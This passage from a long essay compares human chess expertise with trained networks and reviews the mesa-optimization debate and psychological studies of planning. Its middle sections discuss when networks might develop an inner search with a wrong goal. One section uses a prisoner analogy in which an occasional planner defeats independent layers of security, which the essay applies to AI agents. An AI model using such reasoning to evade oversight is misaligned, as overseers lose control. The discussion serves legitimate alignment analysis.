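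The failures of Ruoss and colleagues' network show more clearly how it differs from a human player. In one game, a smaller version could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it chose the longer line. Its training had given every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so training did not favor the faster one. A human player who sees a mate in five remembers it and plays it out, but the network kept no record of its plan. It could therefore start a different winning line on the next move, and it sometimes drew games it had been winning.

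To remedy this, the researchers brought back search. When both the network and Stockfish gave all of the network's top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from search, though only in games the network had nearly won. The program also needed a special rule to avoid draws by repetition, because the network's input did not show which positions had already occurred.

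Chess masters who reviewed the games found that the network played aggressively and often gave up material for a long-term advantage. In most of the games it lost to other programs, a single tactical blunder caused the loss. In one game it strongly favored a rook capture that Stockfish rated a mistake, but on the next move its evaluation matched Stockfish's. Looking one move further ahead would have exposed the error. De Groot's players made this kind of correction when they went back to a candidate move.

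Unfamiliar positions caused a larger drop. The smallest network had a rating of 2054 against programs on Lichess but only 1539 at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. Gobet and Simon had also found, using mirrored boards, that human chess knowledge is partly tied to particular squares. The results are not directly comparable, because one measures playing strength and the other memory. A person in an unfamiliar position can also calculate more, which this network had no way to do.

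### What the designers supplied

These programs are good evidence that training can turn the results of slow search into quick judgment. The Hex program is the clearest case, because its network played about as well as the search it had imitated. This shows that the process works, which makes it a more credible account of human practice, but it doesn't show that people learn the same way.

AlphaGo Zero's progress gives some reason to doubt that programs and people learn Go in the same way. It learned many of the standard corner sequences and tactics that Go players know, but it learned ladders only much later in training. A ladder is a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board, and it is one of the first things human beginners learn. Following a ladder takes many moves of lookahead but very little judgment. A beginner can do it after a short explanation, while AlphaGo Zero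 had no explanation and had to discover the pattern in its own games.

The designers of these programs built the search in, as Leela's designers did, so it isn't evidence that training produces search. AlphaGo Zero ran its tree search from the first training game, when its weights were still random.

A strong human player also learns when a position needs long thought and when a recapture is obvious, and may change what they are looking for partway through the search. AlphaZero, by contrast, ran 800 simulations for every move in training, whether the move was forced or difficult. The network learned where to direct those simulations, but the designers decided how many to run and how to combine their results.

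Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that plays without an explicit search algorithm, which makes it a more useful case. They concluded that a network can learn to approximate Stockfish's search algorithm, but their results show only that it approximates Stockfish's scores. It could do this by looking ahead within its layers or by recognizing a very large number of patterns. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside a Leela network.

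If a network looked ahead a little further with each layer, deeper networks should play better. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of weights, which gives only weak evidence on this question. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of a set of puzzles, so extra depth stopped helping at about 16 layers. But a network with four layers solved only 40.5%, compared with 54.7% for one with two layers, which suggests that something besides depth affected the results.

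## The chess master in arguments about learned optimization, 2019–2024

In 2019 nobody could see inside a chess network well enough to tell whether it looked ahead. Hubinger and colleagues therefore argued from general principles about when training would produce an inner search and when it would produce only heuristics. Their main example was the human brain. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, and most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics that evolution has tuned. People also search for ways to reach their own goals, which is how they built computers and why some decide not to have children. The researchers called this an evocative analogy and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Their paper mentioned chess as a task that seems to require search. Researchers began using the chess master as an example later, mostly to argue that networks would rely on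 heuristics.

### When training should favor an inner search

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network that learned them would not need search. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the same game in his Alignment Newsletter to illustrate the opposite outcome, in which someone looking through possible programs might find good rules of thumb first and minimax, a search algorithm, later. Both programs can play well, so which one training produces depends on what it favors besides good play.

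Hubinger and colleagues measured the work of finding good behavior in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Training can do this work in advance by tuning heuristics, or the trained network can do it by searching when it runs. Training a network usually takes far more computation than running it, so the researchers expected most networks of the time to be collections of finely tuned heuristics.

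Chess, Go and shogi looked like exceptions, because the best programs for those games ran a hand-written tree search. The researchers thought if a plain network learned to play chess well by trial and error, it would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024 comes close to this case, though it learned from Stockfish's scores rather than by trial and error.

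A small model shows why variety should matter. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing completely different behavior. Training can supply P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and has to divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training should settle on the x that makes this total largest. The table uses invented numbers, with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

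| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits from tuning | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are ten kinds of situation, but with a thousand it makes the total ten times larger, and training should put everything into it. An extra bit of search is worth building as long as training uses fewer than N bits to build it, where N is the number of kinds of situation.

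The researchers said that this model makes many questionable assumptions. The least plausible for chess is that every situation needs completely different behavior. If that were true, a master's tens of thousands of chunks would be useless in a new position. The model also assumes that a search of a given power takes about the same effort to build in any environment. One reader of the paper's online version objected that this could hold only for an idealized all-purpose searcher, because humans have to know a domain to search it well. The reply conceded that the effort of building a search and the effort of learning a domain were not fully independent. Human chess supports the objection, since how well a player searches depends on the patterns that guide the search.

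Like variety, simplicity can push training towards search, because training tends to favor simple solutions and a search procedure can be a very compact way to encode complicated behavior. A list of every turn in one long maze takes more space than a general method for finding a path through any maze. A training process that strongly favored short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver after seeing only one maze.

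Hubinger and colleagues listed several other conditions.

| Condition | Effect on inner search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty on running time | Less likely | Training does more of the work in advance |
| Memory between steps | More likely | The network can store partial results and calculate for longer |
| Training by small improvements | Less likely | Half of a search procedure may bring no benefit |
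| A tree search supplied by programmers | Less likely | The network has less left to gain from its own |
| Tasks that involve predicting people | More likely | A network that models human planning might reuse the same machinery to plan |

Some features of Leela's network make a mesa-optimizer more likely, and others make one less likely. The network processes an enormous variety of positions, but it has a fixed number of layers, keeps none of its calculations from one move to the next, and works inside a program that already searches. The Sokoban network carries its internal state forward and has no tree search around it. On this account it was a more likely place to find a mesa-optimizer, and researchers have since made a stronger case for one there.

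### A child, a puzzle and the word "search"

In the comments on the online version, one reader argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance at chess, given a large enough network and enough training. Another reader answered with a game designed to defeat heuristics. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after each turn the scrambling function SHA-256 replaces the string with one that looks random. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string's first bit is 1. Similar strings lead to unrelated results, so a player has no patterns to recognize, but searching the 1,024 possible sequences of moves solves the game easily. The first reader agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but did not yet know how to define them.

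Someone else suggested machine learning as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. The skeptic replied that people learn reasonably well and don't search, depending on how loosely one uses the word. The commenter who had suggested it disagreed, having watched their child play logic puzzles. The child began each new game with a lot of random trial and error, moving pieces and backtracking. As her intuition improved, she recognized solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw a new level. When the puzzles got harder, or changed so much that her intuitions no longer worked, she went back to trial and error.

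The skeptic agreed that imagining moves and their results looks like search when a person knows the rules, but added that people usually lack a good model of the situation and then need something else. This limits the example, because the child's logic puzzle had fixed rules and she could undo mistakes. Her progress still resembles the training of the Hex program, in which the network learned from search results and then guided further search. Unlike the program, she searched more when her recognition failed.

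*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* used a similar doubt about people to argue against the 2019 definition. The definition requires an explicitly represented objective, but most human optimization is implicit, so people would clearly not qualify even though they were supposed to be the standard example. In the comments, the post's author added that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives, and that the heuristics that propose them contribute most to the decision. The estimate is about right for De Groot's grandmasters, who considered about four first moves in Position A, but they also followed those moves through many replies. Another commenter answered that choosing among alternatives continuously trains the heuristics. In that case, the choosing could be the most important part even if it contributed little to any single decision.

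Shah took a middle position. In the newsletter, he said learned optimizers were quite likely if people ever built artificial general intelligence, because gradient descent seemed too weak to produce such a system's abilities by itself. He thought most intelligence is closer to control than to selection, a distinction he took from the researcher Abram Demski. A selection process can try many options and compare them, while a controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, has to steer along a single path. Shah later wrote that he found it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense, but he still expected systems whose abilities carried over to new situations while their objectives did not.

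### The cost of search inside a network

In August 2022, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* challenged the argument that gradient descent favors search because search programs are compact. Human programmers like short programs, and the shortest program for a problem is often a search. Bogosort, an extreme example, shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting method to describe, but it is too slow to be practical.

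Gradient descent adjusts a calculation of fixed size. The post gives an example with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any step used for search could have been used for better heuristics, and a network gains little or nothing from having a short description. The post allows an exception for tasks such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. It also notes that evolution has to fit its instructions for a brain into DNA, which favors compact designs, while gradient descent sets each weight directly.

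This is a good objection to inferring "training favors search" from "search is short". It doesn't establish that heuristics are always the better use of 50 steps, because on some tasks a few steps of look-ahead in the right place might help more than another layer of pattern recognition.

John Wentworth, whose version of the compactness argument the post had quoted, replied in the comments that he used "search" more broadly, to include any general method that takes a problem from a wide range and returns a good plan. He wrote that people with a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, not on particular solutions. The post's author would call that "not very search-like", because a person might directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities.

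Defining search by the number of possibilities considered does not work well for chess players. By that measure, de Groot's grandmasters would barely count as searching, while Campitelli's grandmaster, who visited far more positions from the same starting point, clearly would. All of them followed the consequences of moves and compared the results, which meets the definition of search used here. Much of the disagreement about whether people "do search" comes from using the word sometimes for the process and sometimes for the number of options considered.

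### The grandmaster with one second to move

A 2022 post, written in reply to researchers who spoke of looking for "the optimizer module", compared a network to a grandmaster with one second to move. Its writers had first pictured an inner optimizer as something clean, such as a Monte Carlo tree search hidden in the weights, but came to expect a messy stack of heuristics that borrows parts of several search methods.

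They based this partly on how strong players think when they do have time. Such players follow a few lines, ignore most moves, and skip steps whose outcome they already know. In a familiar position, for example, a player might know the best play for the next five moves. According to the post, players skip more steps as they improve. This fits Gobet's Swiss masters on Position A, but not the stronger players on Campitelli's hard problems, who searched more.

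The other reasons concern how networks are built. If a network with n layers could manage only n steps of tree search, it would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for heuristics. A network without recurrence can't run the same layer repeatedly, so it would also need a separate copy of the search procedure in each layer that ran it. Networks can store several features in the same set of numbers and work on them at once, which favors compressed shortcuts over a single tidy procedure. And most tasks don't need open-ended search, because good heuristics come close enough to its results.

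Some features of these networks do allow partial search. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running set of numbers that later layers can read. An early layer could propose a move, a middle layer could represent the position after it, and a later one could evaluate that position. The post therefore predicted that these networks would contain elements of limited-depth search, with different heuristics in different layers.

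The post's empirical evidence was AlphaGo Zero's rating of 3,055 without tree search, which it described as higher than the best human players' ratings. That comparison is doubtful, because the network alone was rated slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, who was not among the world's strongest players. The post acknowledged that the rating couldn't show whether the network simulated moves or only had heuristics that approximated the results of doing so.

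The writers also made testable predictions. They expected that a network trained on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, would not rediscover the standard exact methods. One such method solves the problem for every smaller limit and builds up from there. They predicted that networks trained on mazes or chess would likewise not apply one procedure repeatedly. They expected a general language model such as GPT-3 to choose most of its chess moves using refined heuristics, without calling an internal optimizer. They also expected it to use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though one tree search could handle both.

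Researchers later examined the chess prediction by looking inside Leela's network, but the prediction is loosely worded. A network that represents its own next move, the reply and the move after that is clearly looking ahead. It could do so with a different mechanism in each layer, as the post expected, or with one reusable mechanism, which would count against the post. The prediction about chess and Go is more specific. One commenter agreed that networks would not contain a tree search but still expected general problem-solving circuits that many parts of the network could use. Such shared circuits would contradict the prediction.

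The post uses "mesa-optimization" in two ways. It concludes that current transformers already do some mesa-optimization and that each model generation does more. But it also says that a grandmaster with one second to move is not optimizing, only approximating what optimization would find. Under the 2019 definition, a network that worked only this way would not be a mesa-optimizer. The claim of gradual growth is therefore best read as a claim about abilities that resemble search. Gradual growth gave the writers some hope, because researchers would have time to study those abilities before they became dangerous. They were more pessimistic about finding a general tool to detect them, and about learning how large models plan by studying small ones. They compared the latter to studying how babies plan hand movements in order to understand how adults plan a takeover.

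### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge offered different terms for the two ways of choosing in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best answer to each problem as it arises. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved problems how to go straight from a problem to an answer, which spreads the work of finding solutions over every later use.

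A commenter restated the mathematics more simply. A direct optimizer picks the action y with the lowest loss L(y). An amortized optimizer first chooses the weights φ of a function f to minimize the average loss L(y, f(x)) over a set of solved examples (x, y). It then only has to compute f(x) for a new problem x. In the earlier chess example, the direct optimizer compares White's three moves by looking at Black's replies, and the amortized optimizer gives the answer it learned from similar positions.

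A tree search for chess needs only the rules and a lot of computation, and its moves keep improving with more computation. An amortized player would need to learn from millions of games, and extra computation would only help it match the patterns in those games more closely. Millidge therefore expected amortized systems to be more predictable, to behave mostly as they did in training, and to generalize badly far outside their training data. One commenter thought this inferred too much about what such systems are in principle from how current networks generalize, since almost any behavior can be described as fitting a distribution.

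Millidge argued that people are both direct and amortized optimizers. They respond almost entirely from habit in familiar tasks, or when distracted or tired, but can plan when a task is new and difficult and they have enough mental energy. AlphaGo also combines direct and amortized optimization, but its designers fixed the role of each in advance, while people switch between them as the task demands. Millidge was highly uncertain about what form near-term general AI would take, but thought it would most likely be a hybrid that was mainly amortized.

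This also covers what a system can do when its learned answers are not enough, which the one-second grandmaster leaves out. Millidge thought current networks would struggle to do powerful search within one forward pass, because they have a fixed length and can't easily follow branching possibilities. Search across several passes seemed more feasible, since a language model reads the text it wrote in earlier passes. A commenter replied that nobody really knows what kind of architecture a direct optimizer needs.

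Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) similarly distinguish learning, or amortized inference, from search when a query arrives. They list chain of thought as a search method alongside Monte Carlo tree search. That year OpenAI released the first of its o-series, language models that reason at length before answering, and the old argument resumed. Shah had written that search is computationally inefficient compared with heuristics and that training would select very strongly for efficiency. A commenter called this "quite ironic in retrospect", because AI researchers were now excited about using far more computation on each answer.

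Shah stood by his statement. He had long expected early powerful systems to be expensive to run, and he saw a great difference between a system that gets better results from longer reasoning and one that contains an explicit goal someone could replace. The distinction is sound, because the o-series made search-like reasoning central to the whole system but didn't show what happens in a single pass through the network. But the argument from efficiency had become a much weaker forecast about systems, since developers will pay for slow methods when the answers are sufficiently better.

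### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the full argument from the chess master, but its parts appear throughout their posts and comments. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. Human experts choose mostly by recognition and deliberate only a little.
2. Training puts networks under pressures similar to those that shaped human experts.
3. Trained networks will therefore also choose mostly by heuristics, with fragments of search at most.
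4. A system that searches so little can't pursue a wrong goal well enough to be dangerous.
5. Trained networks are therefore unlikely to become dangerous through an inner search.

The post with the one-second grandmaster supports the first three steps and rejects the last. It raises concerns about models that could plan over long periods and predicts that this ability will grow.

Experts probably deliberate in only a minority of their decisions. Klein's fire commanders usually considered one option, and blitz players often move at once. But how often people deliberate is a poor guide to how much deliberation contributes. Moxley's experts improved on their first idea even in easy positions, and in Gobet's Swiss study the amount of search accounted for some, but less than half, of the stronger players' advantage. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs,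 Russek and colleagues (2026) describe decision tree search as the main framework cognitive scientists now use to model planning. Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that a model of search guided by heuristics captured how people play a board game, but noted that researchers still debated whether skilled people plan further ahead.

A system can be "mostly recognition" and still depend on search. AlphaZero uses nearly all of its computation to run its network, which makes quick judgements of moves and positions. The search that combines those judgements is a small piece of code, but the program lost almost 700 rating points without it. The first premise is therefore acceptable as a description of where the computation goes, but the conclusion follows only if the premise means that search adds little.

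### Whether networks face the same pressures

Networks and experts both have limited computation for each decision, see many similar cases, and benefit from storing answers they would otherwise have to work out again. How far the analogy holds also depends on how many steps a brain and a network can each fit into one decision.

The analogy fits less well with how a grandmaster learned to play. A grandmaster plays well in one second partly because of years of thinking for ten minutes at a time. A network that has only used single forward passes is more like a player who has never had more than a second per move. If such a player needed to look ahead, they would have to do it within that second, because they could not have done the slow thinking beforehand. The policy outputs of AlphaZero and Leela are closer to the grandmaster, since they learned from the results of a search. Language models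 are in between, because they learn partly from text that people wrote after long thought.

Experiments on language models give the second premise some support. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared two ways of training a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A model trained on written-out searches, including their dead ends, closely imitated those searches. A model trained on direct solutions found more efficient strategies by itself. Training that doesn't prescribe a search can evidently lead to better shortcuts, which fits the chess analogy. But the researchers also found that the written searches discouraged reasoning inside the network. The model that wrote less may therefore have calculated more internally, so its efficiency doesn't prove that it relied on heuristics. The results also varied with the task and the size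 of the model.

The evidence makes it reasonable to expect a great many heuristics in any trained network, but gives much less reason to expect that search will be absent or too weak to affect the decision.

### An hour a day

A commenter in the discussion of the term "mesa optimizer" imagined three prisoners to show why rare deliberation could matter. Alice thinks about escaping all the time. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour on escape, half of it watching the guards and half thinking hard in his cell.

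Bob is much more like Carol as a person, but he poses a security problem for the prison's architect that is much more like Alice's. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90% of the time. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Bob can look for a day when one event will disable several layers, or create such a day himself, so the five failures are no longer independent. He will find a good plan later than Alice, but the commenter thought they would differ only in degree.

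This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, because it shows that the share of time a system spends searching is the wrong measure of danger. A commenter on Millidge's post similarly suggested that deliberate experiment is rare even among people but may be the source of their technological dominance. In the comments under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the post's author instead credited human success to language and imitation, which let people build up knowledge together. A commenter replied that culture obviously matters, but that nobody could build a steam engine from a bundle of heuristics without a long process of trial and error. The two views are compatible, because language and imitation can spread what one person discovers in half an hour of thought until everyone else does it out of habit.

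But Bob has advantages that a single forward pass lacks. He remembers yesterday's observations, returns to the same goal every evening, and can think for the full half hour. A grandmaster who had one second to think and then forgot everything could not plan an escape. The prisoner example therefore applies best to systems that keep notes, write out their reasoning, or act over many steps. Many AI agents now do all three, regardless of what happens inside a single pass.

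The fourth premise also doesn't account for systems that are dangerous without searching. The same post describes a small network trained in a game with keys and chests. The network heads for a key if one is in sight and otherwise moves along the wall. It behaves much like a system built to collect keys, but it doesn't compare plans or represent an explicit objective. A system with better heuristics could pursue the wrong thing in the same way across many more situations.

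### New problems

The human evidence can also support the opposite expectation. People recognize what they have met before and deliberate about what they haven't, as the child with the puzzles did. Advanced AI systems will often work on problems nobody has solved, so someone who takes people as a model should expect these systems to search in the cases that matter most. Hubinger and colleagues argued similarly in 2019 that training can only correct a network's heuristics after they fail, while a network that searches can adjust to a new situation immediately.

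This reading fits the psychology at least as well as the example of the grandmaster with one second to move, and it makes better use of the example of the grandmaster with ten minutes. Its weakness is that a system may be unable to deliberate even when a new problem gives it a reason to. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, which played much worse at Chess960, had no slower method to use instead. A network would have to learn such a method in training, which is most likely when the training includes many problems that its heuristics can't solve.

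Another reader of the 2019 paper objected that search also needs accurate knowledge of the available options, their consequences and how good those consequences would be. The rules of chess specify the options and their consequences, but a new problem in the world may come with none of this knowledge. The programs that learned the video games StarCraft and Dota had no perfect simulator to search with, and their developers did not use AlphaZero's approach. The fire chiefs at the ruptured oil tank compared options far more often than officers at other fires, as the opposite reading predicts, but they still had to send for people who had fought such a fire before.

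## Measuring how far people plan, 2011–2026

Since about 2011, psychologists have increasingly tried to infer planning from people's choices instead of from what people report about their own thinking. They build computer models of several possible ways of deciding, use each model to predict what a person will do next, and see which predicts best. This is difficult partly because two quite different ways of deciding can lead to the same choices.

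### Two choices and a reward

The most influential of these experiments is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) to separate two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it based on the outcome. A model-based learner knows what each action tends to lead to and uses this to work out which action is best now.

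On each trial, the participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to screen a 70% of the time and to screen b the other 30%, while B does the reverse. The participant then chooses between two more symbols on that screen, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning them.

Suppose someone picks A, lands on the less likely screen, b, and wins. A model-free learner picks A again because A was just followed by a win. A model-based learner raises its estimate of screen b and switches to B, which usually leads there. If both screens seemed worth 0.50 and the win raises screen b to 0.60, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57.

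| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats the first choice | Repeats |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual screen, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switches | Repeats |

The 17 participants showed signs of both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two kinds of value, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. They also scanned participants' brains during the experiment. Researchers had previously linked activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to purely model-free learning. In these scans, the activity reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Daw and colleagues therefore suspected a more integrated mechanism than two separate systems.

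### Habits that look like plans

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a learner can produce the model-based column of the table without planning. It only needs a habit for each possible result of the last trial. It chooses A after a win on screen a or a loss on screen b, and B after a win on b or a loss on a. It could learn these rules through trial and error and follow them without considering where A or B leads.

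Such rules take a lot of practice to learn, so they are a bigger concern with heavily trained animals than with people who do a couple of hundred trials. But the same concern applies to any attempt to infer planning from behavior, in people or in networks.

Akam and colleagues also found that planning earned nothing extra in the original task. In simulations, the best model-based learner won on 55.7% of trials and the best simple model-free learner on 55.8%, because the 70/30 split makes the first choices differ in expected reward by only 40% as much as the screens do. In a simulated version with an 80/20 split and larger differences in reward, the model-based learner won 64.9% of the time and the model-free learner 59.4%. The 39% weight in the original study is therefore weak evidence of how much people can plan, since they had no financial reason to do it.

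The model-free half of the result is also in doubt. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argued that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can look like they are mixing model-based and model-free learning. Their account of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, traces this suspicion to an earlier experiment in which rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither kind of learning predicts. They decided that the participants had misunderstood the task and rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects. Signs of model-free learning then disappeared almost entirely.

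Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) got a less clean result in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*. They again found that better instructions led to more model-based choices, but reward still had a direct effect. That effect grew when it was easier to associate a stimulus with a particular response, as one would expect of a habit.

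In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach and told people almost nothing. Their 67 healthy volunteers began with a simple model-free strategy. After three sessions of 300 trials, only 10 showed reliable signs of model-based choice. When the researchers then explained the task, model-based choice increased sharply. They also tried three models of people who plan with mistaken beliefs, and all three fitted the earlier sessions worse than the standard models.

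The volunteers' reaction times showed that they had learned more than was evident from their choices. By the end of the first session, they pressed the second key in about 0.40 seconds when the usual option lit up and 0.51 seconds when the unusual one did. They were prepared for what usually came next, but they did not yet use this knowledge to choose. A system can thus represent the likely future without using it to compare options. This distinction also matters when researchers find future moves represented inside a chess network.

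These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. People plan much more when they know how a task works, and otherwise fall back on repeating actions that were rewarded. It is much less clear that one number can measure how model-based a person is, although researchers still use the task this way. For example, *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) uses a version with spaceships and aliens to study self-control in daily life.

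Kuperwajs and colleagues review evidence that people simulate outcomes when they make a choice, when they receive a reward, and while they rest between trials. A quick response may therefore draw on earlier planning. The review also describes theories in which the model-free system learns from model-based simulation, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learns from its search.

### Cutting branches and stopping early

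The two-step task is too shallow to show how people cope with a large search tree. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), participants moved between six states by pressing one of two keys. Each move gained or lost them a known amount, and they had to find the best sequence of two to eight moves. On half the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it played out.

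A few moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group. The best route sometimes took this loss to reach a gain of 140 points. People often missed these routes, and the best explanation was that they stopped examining a branch when they reached the large loss. The researchers call this pruning. Planning three moves with two choices each gives eight sequences, and ruling out one opening move leaves four to examine.

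Pruning cost the group with the 140-point loss nothing, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. It cost the other two groups money, but they kept doing it. They could accept the loss when it came early in a short problem, but they missed the same three-move route when it came at the end of a five-move problem. Huys and colleagues therefore regard pruning as a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort. A chess player with this reflex would tend to reject a queen sacrifice as soon as they imagined losing the queen.

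A model that examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of choices. A model that pruned sequences and also favored states that had usually led to high rewards predicted 91%. Favoring those states was sometimes a mistake. With one move left, people went to a particular state about 40% of the time, although it lost them 20 points and the alternative gained 20. That state was usually worth visiting because a large reward came after it, but this time they had no move left to collect it.

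Another way to save effort is to look a few steps ahead and then rely on a stored value for whatever comes next. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) proposed that people do this in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, and the scheme is now called plan-until-habit. It amounts to pure habit when there are no steps of search and pure planning when the search runs to the end. Shannon's chess program has the same structure, with a hand-written evaluation in place of the habit.

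*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) describes a later version that expands a branch only if the likely improvement in the decision is worth the time. If one option is clearly better than the rest, more search would probably not change the choice, so the search stops. Stored values become more accurate with experience, which leaves less to gain from looking further, so the theory predicts that experienced people search less deeply.

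According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, plan-until-habit can reproduce several results from the pruning task, including the effect of time pressure on depth. But Huys and colleagues had already tested whether people use learned values in place of the branches they cut off, and adding those values did not improve their model. Plan-until-habit is a sensible design for a planner, but the evidence that people use it is mixed.

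### A model of four-in-a-row

Chess gives players plenty of room to plan ahead, but nobody has a model that predicts an individual player's moves by simulating their search. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues chose a game of intermediate complexity. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

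Their model of a player has a heuristic and a search. The heuristic counts five features: pieces near the center, two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. Pairs and threes count only if there is still room to complete the line. Leaving out the center, the value of a position is

V = C × Σ wᵢ nᵢ(player to move) − Σ wᵢ nᵢ(opponent) + noise,

where nᵢ is the number of times feature i appears, wᵢ is its weight, and C adjusts for whose turn it is. With invented weights of 0.5 for a pair and 4 for a three, and with C set to 1, a player with two pairs and a three against one opposing pair has a position worth 1 + 4 − 0.5 = 4.5.

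Before each move, the model drops some features at random for the whole search. If it drops the three in this example, the value falls to 0.5 and it may miss a win on the next move. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret this as a lapse of attention. Dropping features lets the model make human-looking blunders that a player with a perfect view of the board would not make.

The search is best-first, meaning it always extends the line that currently looks best for both sides. In the paper's example, Black has two candidate moves worth 2.3 and 1.8, so the model searches White's replies to the first. White's best reply lowers that move's value to 0.3, so the model switches to the second. It also prunes moves that score far below the best alternative, and after each step it has a fixed chance of stopping.

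This switching resembles the progressive deepening of de Groot's players. Unlike AlphaZero, this model doesn't set aside any search for moves it has seldom tried, so a low early evaluation can make it drop a good move permanently.

### How well the model predicts people

The researchers fitted the model to the moves of 40 people who played each other without a time limit, then tested it on moves they had held back. It predicted 40.8% of these exactly, far above chance on a board that starts with 36 empty squares. They compared it with 22 alternatives, including versions without some of its parts. A model needed the features, the tree search and the oversights to predict people well.

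They also tested the model on things it had not learned from.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two moves in difficult positions (40 people) | 58.6% of choices predicted, where guessing gives 50% |
| Rating the chances of winning in a position (40 people) | Correlation of 0.38 between predicted and actual ratings |
| Time taken over each move (40 people) | Correlation of 0.35 |
| Where players looked (10 people) | Correlation of 0.54 with the squares the model searched |
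| Telling the model's games from human ones (30 observers) | 55.4% correct, where guessing gives 50% |

The eye movements are the most useful of these because they give evidence about how people choose a move, not just which move they choose. Players tended to look at the empty squares that the model visited in its search. But none of the correlations is strong enough to show that people run this particular algorithm. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in thinking time. The results are good evidence that people search selectively in this game, but weaker evidence for the details of the algorithm.

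### What changed with practice

Next, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model separately to each session to see what had changed. They measured planning depth by the length of the principal variation in the model's tree, attention by how often the model dropped features, and heuristic quality by how closely the heuristic's values matched the true values of positions.

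The players gained about 90 Elo points between the first and last sessions. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, with a slightly worse heuristic lowering the gain by about 7. That leaves around 15 points unexplained. Planning depth increased by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in all, even though people played faster in the later sessions.

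Attention contributed at least as much as planning, although the paper's title mentions only planning. The margins of error are too wide to say which mattered more. A player who stops overlooking threes is seeing the board better, which is closer to Chase and Simon's idea of expertise than to Holding's.

The researchers then looked for the same changes outside the laboratory, in a version of the game on the mobile app Peak. They took 1,000 users who had played at least 100 games and divided those games into blocks of 20. From the first block to the last, playing strength rose by roughly 90 points, planning depth increased by a little under one ply, and users overlooked less.

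The app users' heuristic improved too. They began with worse feature weights than the laboratory players, so they had more to learn. Players of a five-feature game soon run out of things to learn about evaluation, unlike chess players. The researchers expect chess and Go experts to have learned features that a beginner would never think of. Their laboratory result therefore can't show that evaluation matters little in chess.

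The time-pressure experiment was meant to check the measure of depth. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. As predicted, estimated depth increased with more time, by about 0.6 plies from the shortest limit to the longest. But they played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features at the longest limit, which canceled the benefit of the extra search.

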